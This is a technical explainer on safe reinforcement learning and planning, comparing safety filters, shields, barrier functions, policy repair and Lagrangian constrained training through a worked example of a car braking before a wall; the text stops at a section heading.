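# Repairing Unsafe Solutions or Searching Only Among Safe Ones in Reinforcement Learning and Planning

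## The problem, the two families of method and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. At each step the agent observes the state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, and ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. A planner has a similar goal, but it uses a model of the world to calculate a good sequence of actions before acting.

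Neither procedure accounts for harm that the reward leaves out. An agent that learns by trial will try dangerous actions, and a planner that minimises travel time may return a route that scrapes an obstacle. Broadly, engineers can either let the agent propose anything and correct its unsafe proposals, or restrict the search to safe options from the start. A large body of work sits between these two approaches, penalising harm during training without forbidding any action.

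### Unsafe before anything has gone wrong

LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, describes a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. It has not hit anything yet, but no steering or braking can prevent a collision. The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* introduced the general concept of a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows.

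An action can therefore be unsafe without doing any damage itself. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, treat this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A car that accelerates towards stopped traffic does not crash at that moment, but a few seconds later it may be too late to brake. They see the same problem in conversation. When a chatbot tells a child to fetch a bowl, the instruction itself does no harm, but the child then puts a metal bowl in the microwave.

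*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, such as contact with the wall. A controlled-invariant set is a set of states in which the agent can always find an action that keeps it inside the set. If the set contains no failure state, an agent that starts inside can avoid failure forever by making sure at each step that the next state is still in the set. The largest such set contains every state from which permanent safety is possible. The safe action set of a state consists of the actions whose every possible next state lies in that largest set, so it excludes an action with even a one-in-a-million chance of leading outside.

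Finding some controlled-invariant set is easy, but finding the largest one is hard. A robot that never moves stays in such a set, though *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) notes that it may not satisfy customers. The paper also describes prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to secure a safe merge. LaValle wrote that sampling-based motion planners do not compute the region of inevitable collision because it is too complicated. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) still describes finding the largest set as an open problem, because exact methods scale badly with the number of state variables and neural approximations often lack guarantees. So in practice, a safety check usually relies on a smaller set that someone has been able to verify, and it rejects some safe actions.

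### Correcting the proposal or limiting the choice

A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes it if the check fails. Filters can check actions in many ways. A shield, for example, is a filter that engineers compute from a finite model and a formal safety rule. A filter is permissive if it changes few or no safe actions, and perfect if it changes none.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods that offer hard guarantees by what they do to the action:

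- Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it. The substitute may be a fixed emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, or a random draw from the verified safe actions.
- Action projection swaps an unsafe action for the closest safe one, which means solving a small optimisation problem at each correction.
- Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so that it can never propose them. With a finite list of actions, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one.

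These methods need different amounts of information. Replacement can work with only a safety check on the proposed action and one manoeuvre known to be safe, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that this may be all that is feasible in complex situations with little time. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for actions such as "turn left" and "stop". Masking needs all or much of the safe action set before the agent acts. If the computer can verify only one or two actions in time, the agent has too little choice to learn properly.

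Both approaches also apply to more than single actions. Policy repair corrects a whole trained policy after testers find violations, then checks it again. Safe-set methods keep an entire search, including a planner's, inside a controlled-invariant set.

Lagrangian methods belong to neither family. The agent searches among all policies, safe and unsafe, and each violation adds to a running total. A Lagrange multiplier sets the penalty for each unit of that total, and training raises the multiplier while the total is too high. Krasowski and colleagues class this as a soft constraint. The agent may explore any action and can be unsafe during training, especially at the beginning, and the final policy has no formal safety guarantee. However, the designer doesn't need a model of the world, which methods with hard guarantees require. This largely explains why most research on safe reinforcement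 learning uses soft constraints.

These methods therefore aim for safety only once training has finished. According to Yang and colleagues, the region of states from which a policy stays safe typically starts small and grows during training. In their braking demonstration, a policy trained for 50 steps drove into states where a crash was inevitable, but after 10,000 steps it mostly stopped doing so.

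Training with a constraint does not always produce a safe policy, however. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) trained several constrained methods on a similar braking task and tested each final policy from the same 15 starting states. PPO-Lagrangian, the standard method of this type, violated the physical stopping condition from at least one of these states, as did two related methods, P3O and CUP. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to respect the limit at every update, was safe from all 15, but its driving cost was on average 39% above the optimum. Hao and colleagues' own method, which trains on an estimate of long-run risk, was also safe from all 15, with a driving cost about 1% above the optimum. Constrained training can therefore produce safe behaviour, at least on a task with two state variables.

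### Never failing, and failing within a budget

The methods also differ in what they promise. Lagrangian methods and CPO address a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a decision problem in which the agent maximises return while its expected total cost stays within a budget. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost and b for the budget. The problem is to maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b. With a multiplier λ it becomes the search for a policy that maximises

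J(π) − λ(C(π) − b),

where λ, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, put it, acts as the "price" of violating the constraint. If entering a failure state costs 1 and everything else costs 0, C(π) is roughly the probability of failure. A budget of 0.01 then accepts a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred. Such a policy is a correct solution to the problem as posed.

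Oh and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the probability of ever entering the failure set be exactly zero. They object to CMDPs because a limit on average cost still permits rare catastrophes on individual runs. A CMDP with a budget of exactly zero also rules out every failure, and Oh and colleagues describe their own problem as that limiting case. Reaching this limit by trial and error is difficult because, as Hao and colleagues observe, feedback about safety becomes sparse as violations become rare.

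Hsu and colleagues discuss an intermediate standard that requires the probability of ever failing to stay below some small number. They consider it suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, whose occasional failures may be tolerable. They are more doubtful about self-driving cars, because extreme events are improbable almost by definition, and a statistical assessment can miss them even when handling them matters most.

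"Never" also needs qualifying, because a hard guarantee holds only under stated operating conditions and relative to a model. Krasowski and colleagues require that model to cover all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. Meeting an expected-cost budget also depends on conditions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Turning Safety into Competence* that a policy within its budget against its training opponents may exceed it against a new one.

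### A car and a wall

A car that cannot reverse is 10 m from a wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s. The agent picks an acceleration between −2 and +2 m/s², and the car holds it for one second. Which accelerations are safe?

Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres. Yang and colleagues use the same rule in their braking task, with stronger brakes. The car is therefore safe while its distance from the wall is at least v²/4. These states form a controlled-invariant set, because full braking uses up distance exactly as fast as it shortens the stopping distance, and the car, which cannot reverse, stays put once it has stopped. It is also the largest such set, because with any less room the car hits the wall even under full braking. At the start the car needs 4 m to stop and is 10 m from the wall.

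After one second at acceleration a, the speed is 4 + a and the distance is 10 − 4 − a/2 = 6 − a/2. The next state is safe if

6 − a/2 ≥ (4 + a)²/4,

which simplifies to a² + 10a − 8 ≤ 0, or a ≤ √33 − 5 ≈ 0.745. The safe action set runs from −2 to about 0.745 m/s².

Suppose now that the agent proposes +2. The table gives the situation one second later.

| Treatment of the proposal | Acceleration used (m/s²) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) |
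|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | −4 |
| Projection | 0.745 | 5.63 | 4.74 | 5.63 | 0 |
| Replacement by full braking | −2 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Without a safeguard, the car is still 5 m from the wall, but even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall one second later at 4 m/s. A check for collisions within the next second would have allowed every acceleration in the range, including +2.

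Projection keeps as much of the proposed action as safety allows, which leaves no margin, so the car must brake fully from then on. Replacement gives up much more speed and leaves 6 m to spare. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 1.5 m/s², the car cannot stop in time after the projected action, because it needs about 7.5 m and has 5.63 m. Under replacement, the car brakes at once and still stops in time.

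Under masking, the agent cannot propose +2 m/s². If its options were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 m/s², the mask would remove 1 and 2, and a policy that had given each option a probability of one fifth would now give each of the remaining three a probability of one third.

A Lagrangian agent may choose +2, and early in training it probably will. Suppose the extra speed adds 3 units of reward, a crash subtracts λ, and the alternative is a policy that never crashes. The agent does better by crashing while λ is below 3. If the limit is 0.01 crashes per episode, the exact solution sets λ to 3, which makes the agent indifferent between the two options, and has it choose +2 in one episode out of a hundred. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a CMDP may need a randomised policy like this to meet its limits exactly.

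### Three questions, and what would count as evidence

How reliably does each approach prevent harm? How easily can an opponent, or the agent's own optimisation, exploit it? What do the agent and its designers learn about dangerous options from using it?

The evidence for reliability consists of proofs and counts of violations. A proof is only as useful as its assumptions are accurate for the system in use, as the wet road example shows. Counts should separate training from deployment and cover many starting states. They should also state what qualifies as a violation, because Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often excuse unavoidable collisions that other agents cause. One violation disproves a claim that a system never fails, but a count of zero doesn't prove it. A thousand independent episodes without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of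 about 0.3%.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the game's value is the payoff a player can secure with the best possible play. Wu and colleagues define a policy's exploitability as that value minus the policy's payoff against the opponent that targets it best. They study a game in which two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. An opponent can win by luring a reckless robot into a violation or by running past an overly cautious one. Nobody can test every opponent, so they report the net win rate of the strongest one they tried. That figure is best read as a lower bound, since an untested opponent might do better.

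The agent's own optimiser can act as an adversary by exploiting flaws in how safety is specified or checked. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a hand-written reward may overlook details and so let an agent score well by behaving unsafely. The same concern applies to a cost function or a flawed safety check. Tests with random disturbances reveal little about this risk. It is more informative to compare how the safeguard performs under random errors with how it performs under a deliberate search for states in which it fails.

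On the last question, the approaches leave different records. A projection filter can log that the agent proposed +2 m/s² and that the correction was 1.255 m/s². The log also gives the intervention rate, which is the share of steps in which the filter changes the action. A masked agent produces no such log, although the mask lists the actions it excluded in each state. A Lagrangian agent's own experience includes the crashes, and according to Kushwaha and colleagues, a high final multiplier means that the agent is giving up a lot of reward to reduce cost. The direct test of what the agent itself has learned is to remove the safeguard and count violations. Under projection, every proposal from 0.745 to 2 m/s² produced the same motion of the car, so an agent trained that way may never have learned what +2 does.

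## How unsafe actions and finished policies are repaired

For the car and the wall, a formula for the stopping distance determines which accelerations are safe. Most systems have no such formula, so a safety filter needs another way to judge a proposed action. Engineers mainly use a shield computed from a finite model, a safety value function, a control barrier function, or a simulated backup manoeuvre. If the action fails the check, the filter also needs a substitute action. Policy repair uses similar calculations but changes the policy itself.

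### Shields built from a rule and a finite model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate the classical construction with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The construction has five steps:

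1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". An algorithm turns the rule into an automaton, which keeps track of what the rule still demands, such as how much longer the valve must stay open.
2. The designer also writes a coarse finite model of the environment, called an abstraction. For the tank, it covers the water level and the limits on the flow, but not the energy use.
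3. Combining the automaton and the abstraction gives a game between two players. One picks the next observation from those the abstraction allows, and the other picks the action. The game for the tank has 602 states.
4. To solve the game, the algorithm starts with every state that doesn't break the rule. It deletes any state in which some observation leaves no action leading to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. The states that remain form the winning region, which is the finite counterpart of the largest controlled-invariant set.
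5. The shield allows an action only if the next state is certain to lie in the winning region.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100, and the rule requires it to stay below 100. When the level is low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it stops the inflow for at least three seconds.

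Every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the agent in the region, so a shield that starts there never runs out of safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more actions than necessary. For any blocked action, they construct an environment, consistent with the abstraction, where that action might lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

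Both results depend on the abstraction. If 3 litres per second flowed into the real tank, the guarantee would no longer hold, because the construction counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the shield. A coarser abstraction makes the game easier to solve, but it includes more behaviour that never occurs in reality, so the shield blocks more safe actions.

### Shields that allow some risk

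Because a classical shield accepts no risk at all, it may rule out nearly everything in a random environment. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action with the safest one available. Let r(s, a) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. Their shield allows a if

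δ · r(s, a) ≤ the smallest r(s, b) over all actions b,

where the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry at most twice the risk of the safest one. If the safest action carries a risk of 1%, the shield allows risks up to 2%, but if the safest carries 40%, it allows up to 80%. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has at least one option.

This calculation needs the probability of each possible next state, which depends partly on how other vehicles or robots are likely to move. Jansen and colleagues estimate those movements from observations in small, similar settings. They also leave out everything that affects only the reward, such as which rewards the agent has already collected. In their experiments, this made the safety model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

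A relative threshold doesn't limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent makes two choices in a row and can never get its risk below 10%. Each time, the riskier option raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. An agent that takes the riskier option both times has a 27.1% chance of reaching the bad state.

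An absolute limit on the probability of failure over the whole run is harder to enforce. Suppose the limit is 50% and the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each offering one fatal action and one harmless action. A policy meets the limit if it takes the fatal action in only one room, but always fails if it takes it in both. A shield that observes the agent in one room has no information about what it would have done in the other. Heck and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no shield can make every policy safe and also leave every already safe policy unchanged.

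A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every path the agent did not take. It keeps every policy within the safety limit but blocks many acceptable ones. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on those paths, so it never blocks an acceptable policy but may allow an unacceptable one. Designers can also start with a very strict shield and add choices from a log, keeping each addition only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. Choices can be added safely between episodes, but adding them during an episode can let unsafe policies through.

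*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the problem by requiring more information from the agent. It adds a risk budget to the state. This budget starts at the limit for the whole run, and with each action the agent also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no budget may be smaller than the lowest risk achievable from its state. In the example of the two rooms, a fatal action needs a budget of 1. An agent that starts with 0.5 can take that action in only one room, and must decide which room before entering either. If even the safest policy exceeds the limit from the start, no such shield exists.

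This method requires exact transition probabilities, which designers rarely know. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from samples, put a confidence interval around each estimate and build the shield for the worst case within those intervals. In their simulations, this shield met the required safety level, whereas a shield built from the estimates alone often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. However, in one version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were too wide to build a robust shield. A simulator supplied the data, between 10 and 20,000 samples for every pair of state and action. Collecting them in the real world would mean trying the dangerous actions too.

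If the observations are camera images, nobody can list the states in advance. Latent shielding uses a neural network that compresses the observations and predicts how the compressed state will change. The shield tests an action by simulating it in this learned model. According to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, such shields generally have no guarantees for a finite amount of data.

### Safety values from reachability analysis

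For continuous quantities such as position and speed, reachability analysis calculates how much margin the system has left. Let c(s) measure the margin in state s, with negative values for unsafe states. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, define the safety value of a state under a given policy as the lowest margin along the trajectory that follows. A safety filter needs the same quantity under the safest possible policy, which satisfies

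V(s) = min{ c(s), max over a of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a. If V(s) is zero or more, the agent can stay safe forever, so the states with such values form the largest controlled-invariant set. The filter allows an action if V(s′) ≥ 0. If wind or another driver also affects the motion, the calculation takes the worst case over what they might do.

For the car, if c is the distance d from the wall, the safety value is d − v²/4, the distance that would be left after full braking.

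The standard method computes V on a grid, which quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables require 10,000 grid points, but six variables would require a trillion. For larger systems, a neural network called a safety critic can approximate V. But if it overestimates a state's value, the filter may allow an action that leads to that state and makes failure inevitable.

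### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is also zero or positive in a safe set and negative outside it, but this set need not be the largest one. Designers often write h by hand. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. The filter requires

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive number. The left side is the rate at which h changes. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

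If the agent proposes u₀, the filter finds the closest action that meets this condition:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x) and the limits on u.

In any given state, the inequality is linear in u. If the limits on u are also linear, the repair problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can often solve in milliseconds. The designer needs the equations of motion and a suitable h, but no grid.

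For the car, h = d − v²/4. At 10 m from the wall and 4 m/s, h is 6, and with α = 1 the condition becomes −4 − 2u ≥ −6, or u ≤ 1. The guarantee depends on the filter recalculating continuously. If the car held 1 m/s² for a whole second, it would be 5.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s and would need 6.25 m to stop.

For a controller that acts once a second, the designer must compare h before and after the step. One option is to let h lose at most half its value each second. After the first second, h must then be at least 3, which limits the acceleration to at most about −0.42 m/s². The filter makes the car brake slightly, even though coasting would have been safe. This leaves enough margin for the car to stop in time even on the wet road, which it could not do after projection onto the edge of the safe action set.

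### Checking for a backup trajectory

A predictive filter avoids calculating the whole safe set in advance by always keeping a backup plan that ends in a known safe state, such as the car at a standstill. When the agent proposes an action, the filter simulates that action followed by a new backup plan. If the simulation reaches a known safe state without failure, the filter allows the action, and the new plan replaces the old one. Otherwise, the system carries out the next step of the old plan, which passed the check earlier. As long as the model is accurate and the system starts with a valid plan, it always has a way to avoid failure.

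The number of actions that pass depends on the backup plan. With full braking as the backup, the filter for the car allows accelerations up to 0.745 m/s², the true limit. With gentle braking at 1 m/s² as the backup, the filter allows at most about −0.47 m/s², so even coasting fails the check. Some filters search for a suitable backup trajectory at every step instead of using a fixed manoeuvre. They can allow more actions, but the search takes time and may miss a suitable trajectory.

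A single simulated trajectory also does not account for disturbances. To guarantee safety, the filter has to check every trajectory that could follow, so the designer needs a bound on the model's errors.

| Check | Model it needs | When the main calculation happens | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A finite model of what can happen next, with probabilities if some risk is acceptable | Before use | Number of states |
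| Safety value function | Equations of motion and bounds on disturbances | Before use | Number of state variables |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion | At every step, once the designer has found h | Difficulty of finding h |
| Predictive filter | A simulator with error bounds and a safe end state | At every step | Time available per step |

### Choosing the substitute

The simplest substitute for an unsafe action comes from a failsafe controller, such as one that brakes fully. A predictive filter already has such a controller ready. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield fixes one safe action in advance for each situation. They also suggest having the agent rank actions. The shield then uses the first safe one, and makes its own choice only if all the ranked actions are unsafe.

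If the agent's policy is random, Heck and colleagues draw the substitute from the safe actions in proportion to the probabilities the policy gave them, so the choice still reflects the agent's preferences. If the policy gave every safe action zero probability, they choose a safe action uniformly at random.

For a proposed action a₀, projection solves this problem:

minimise ‖a − a₀‖² subject to a being in the safe action set.

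The quadratic program for a control barrier function is one such projection, with the barrier condition defining the safe set. Projection is easiest when this set is convex, meaning every action on the straight line between two safe actions is also safe. The set may not be convex when a car has to steer around an obstacle. The car might be safe if it turns at least 10° to the left or right, but not if it turns less. Projection would change a proposal of 1° left to 10° left and a proposal of 1° right to 10° right, so a tiny change in the proposal sends the car round the other side of the obstacle. Finding the closest safe action in a nonconvex set is also slower, and the solver may run out of time.

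### When no safe action remains

An unexpected disturbance can push the system outside its controlled-invariant set, where a safe action may no longer exist, but some actions are still better than others. Once the car has accelerated at 2 m/s² for a second, it hits the wall at 4 m/s under full braking, but at 6 m/s if it coasts. A safety value function can rank these actions, unlike a check that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so the designer can have the filter choose the one with the highest value. Likewise, Jansen and colleagues' shield can fall back on the action with the lowest risk.

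Projection can also fail because the designer chose a poor constraint. Suppose the barrier function is the distance to the wall, and the rule is again that it may lose at most half its value each second. A car 10 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s may accelerate at 2 m/s², because it will be exactly 5 m from the wall after one second. It must then brake at more than 7 m/s² to satisfy the rule, but its brakes can achieve only 2 m/s², so the optimisation problem has no solution. The crash is now inevitable. A valid barrier function must account for the strength of the brakes.

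When no solution satisfies the safety constraint, engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the constraint for a large penalty. The problem then always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe. They can instead switch to a failsafe controller, which helps only if its manoeuvre is still safe from the current state.

### Finding and fixing faults in a trained policy

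A filter must stay in place as long as the agent operates, but a repaired policy can run without one after passing a final check. Boetius and Leue describe a loop that searches for a counterexample, a starting state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. The loop then changes the policy to remove the counterexample and searches again. It keeps all earlier counterexamples so that later changes don't bring back old failures.

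The search can use a falsifier or a verifier. A falsifier finds real failures, usually quickly, but it can miss some. A verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the policy is safe. However, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the computation needed to check a neural network for unsafe actions grows exponentially with the network's size in the worst case.

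Many practical tools calculate a set that is certain to contain every state the policy can reach. If this set contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe. If it does contain one, the policy may be able to reach that state, or the set may be too large and include unsafe states that the policy can't reach.

Ordinary testing can miss failures that these tools find. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six policies for CartPole, a task in which a moving cart must balance a pole. All six had near-perfect average scores, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states.

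Changing the last action before a failure often doesn't help, because the failure may already have been inevitable by then. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) therefore works backwards from the failure. Its method, ReachECO, applies to policies that divide the state space into cells and use one action throughout each cell. When the verifier finds a region from which the policy may fail, ReachECO looks for another action that avoids the failure. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer. A solver then picks an action for each cell so that all the fixes work together, favoring actions close to the original ones. The final patch changes the policy only in the cells it lists.

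König and colleagues instead retrain the policy. Their method, VESPA, repairs decision trees, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests. It traces each failure back up to 10 steps in CartPole, or up to 200 in a second task. Half of the new training episodes then start from the earlier states found this way, so training covers states where the policy is likely to fail.

ReachECO repaired all five controllers in a cruise-control task, and the verifier proved them safe for an unlimited time. When Kresse and colleagues specified in advance which states made a collision inevitable, the method changed about 8% of the policy. Retraining the same type of controller on its failures also led to a proof of safety, but changed about 97% of the policy. In a different driving task, the original controller did not fail in 1,000 test runs, yet the verifier could not prove it safe until ReachECO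 had changed 39 cells. Those changes may have removed rare failures, or they may only have compensated for an overcautious calculation. All the systems had few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge.

The evidence for VESPA is more mixed. In the second task, MountainCarContinuous, a car must build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. VESPA produced a provably safe policy in 53 of 60 runs, but "safe" here meant that the car always reached the top within 200 steps, so the result is weak evidence that VESPA prevents harm. The same loop without the special starting states succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, which suggests that much of the improvement came from further training and repeated verification. In CartPole, the average number of provably safe steps rose from about 64 to at least 93, but no policy reached the full 200 because the verifier ran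 out of memory. The average score also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

### Why one fix can cause another failure, and when the loop ends

In a neural network, the same weights help determine the action in many states, so correcting the action in one state can make it wrong in another. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) studies policies whose weights a language model writes directly. It describes a policy that met its requirement until a dataset-based repair changed it. For future work, it proposes that a language model could edit a few weights of a faulty policy, followed by a formal check.

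A local patch can also cause new failures. A car that brakes earlier reaches the next bend at a different speed and may enter states that the original policy never visited. ReachECO therefore repeats the verification from the earliest step that the patch affects. Two fixes may need different actions in the same cell, such as braking to avoid one obstacle and accelerating to avoid another. In that case, ReachECO looks for a fix at an earlier step.

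Repairs can undo each other. Boetius and Leue train a safety critic alongside the policy, because simulating every candidate policy would be too slow. As the critic learns to predict the new policy's failures, it may lose the ability to predict those of the original. Training can then return the policy to its original weights, and the loop starts again. They suggest keeping the old unsafe trajectories in the critic's training data, but they haven't tested the algorithm experimentally.

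Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when the loop is certain to end. Their models turn an input directly into an output, which is simpler than a policy acting over many steps. If the verifier always returns the worst violation, the loop ends for linear models and single neurons whose inputs lie within a box, because the worst violation is always at one of the box's finitely many corners. The loop may run forever for neural networks with unbounded inputs, and whether it always ends for those with bounded inputs, the usual case, remained open.

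The counterexample the verifier returns can also determine whether the repair finishes. Suppose a model computes θ − x, and the result must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. The repair keeps θ as small as it can, so the right answer is θ = 1. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, a single fix is enough. A verifier that stops at the first violation it finds might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each fix raises θ just enough to remove the latest violation, so the loop never ends. This problem did not occur in Boetius and colleagues' experiments. On the larger networks, stopping at the first violation usually made the repair faster, because each search took less time.

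ReachECO always stops if its solver finds a solution whenever one exists, because it has finitely many cells, actions and time steps. However, it may stop with the result "unknown", which means that it found no repair among the actions it searched. VESPA stops after at most 11 rounds of retraining in CartPole and 5 in MountainCarContinuous, whether or not it has a proof. Any proof from either method covers only the dynamics and starting states given to the verifier.

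## How training under constraints and search inside a safe set work

Engineers can build safety into the search itself instead of correcting an agent's actions or its finished policy. They can penalize the agent for the harm it causes, or confine the search to options they already know to be safe.

### Putting a price on harm

Lagrangian methods look for the policy that maximises the Lagrangian, J(π) − λ(C(π) − b), where J(π) is the expected return, C(π) the expected cost and b the budget. While λ stays fixed, b does not affect which policy scores best. As Kushwaha and colleagues show, the agent then has an ordinary learning problem with reward r − λc at each step, where r is the original reward and c the cost. Any standard algorithm can work on it.

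Choosing λ is harder. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but limited the cost it could incur for leaving a narrower safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot pursued the reward and incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

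Lagrangian methods therefore adjust λ during training. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that alternates between two updates:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm uses them to improve the policy at the current value of λ.
2. The algorithm compares the average cost Ĉ with the limit and changes the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − b)), where η is a step size.

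The multiplier falls again while the agent is under budget, but it can't go below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for causing harm.

The convergence proofs for this procedure require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that, as a result, the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. The right value of λ can also change as the agent learns. In Achiam and colleagues' tests, the four-legged robot roughly met its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. The cost then jumped because λ could not rise fast enough.

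When harms are rare, a batch of episodes gives an unreliable estimate of how often they occur. Suppose a policy crashes in exactly 5% of episodes and the limit is also 5%. A batch of 20 episodes has a 36% chance of containing no crashes, in which case the algorithm lowers the penalty for crashing even though the policy's true crash rate is already at the limit.

The average also does not show which actions led to the cost. Many algorithms therefore train a cost critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost from each state. Comparing its predictions with what happened gives an action's cost advantage, which is how much more cost the action leads to than the policy's average choice in that state. A second critic does the same for reward. Some earlier methods trained a single critic on reward and cost combined, but its predictions go out of date whenever λ changes. Stooke and colleagues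 keep the critics separate for this reason. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not make policy updates too large.

### A careful policy and a fast one

Suppose the agent can learn only two policies. The careful policy has a return of 60 and never crashes. The fast one has a return of 100 but crashes an average of 0.2 times per episode. The constraint allows an average of at most 0.05 crashes per episode.

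An agent that uses the fast policy in a share p of its episodes averages 0.2p crashes per episode, so it stays within the limit of 0.05 if p is at most 0.25. At p = 0.25, its average return is 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 70, the highest possible within that limit.

With a penalty of λ, the fast policy is worth 100 − 0.2λ and the careful one is worth 60, so the two are equal at λ = 200. The agent prefers the fast policy when λ is lower than that and the careful one when it is higher. The table starts with λ at 190 and uses a step size of 400. It assumes that the algorithm finds the better policy and measures its cost exactly in every round.

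| Round | λ | Policy the agent chooses | Crashes per episode | Return | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | Fast | 0.2 | 100 | +60 |
| 2 | 250 | Careful | 0 | 60 | −20 |
| 3 | 230 | Careful | 0 | 60 | −20 |
| 4 | 210 | Careful | 0 | 60 | −20 |
| 5 | 190 | Fast | 0.2 | 100 | +60 |

The cycle then repeats. Over four rounds, the agent averages 0.05 crashes per episode and a return of 70, the same as the best mixture. But whenever it uses the fast policy, it crashes at four times the permitted rate. If the designer stops training after a round with the fast policy and deploys that policy, it will exceed the budget for as long as it runs.

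A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 200 but does not stop the switching. Setting λ to exactly 200 doesn't help either, because the fast policy, the careful policy and every mixture of them then score the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the 25% mixture. To get that mixture, the designer has to save both policies and use the fast one in a randomly chosen quarter of the episodes.

An average can also hide episodes with much higher costs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the costs incurred while a Lagrangian method trained a simulated car to drive to a series of goals. The average cost per episode was 16.65, but one episode in ten had a cost of at least 51.

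### Damping the swings

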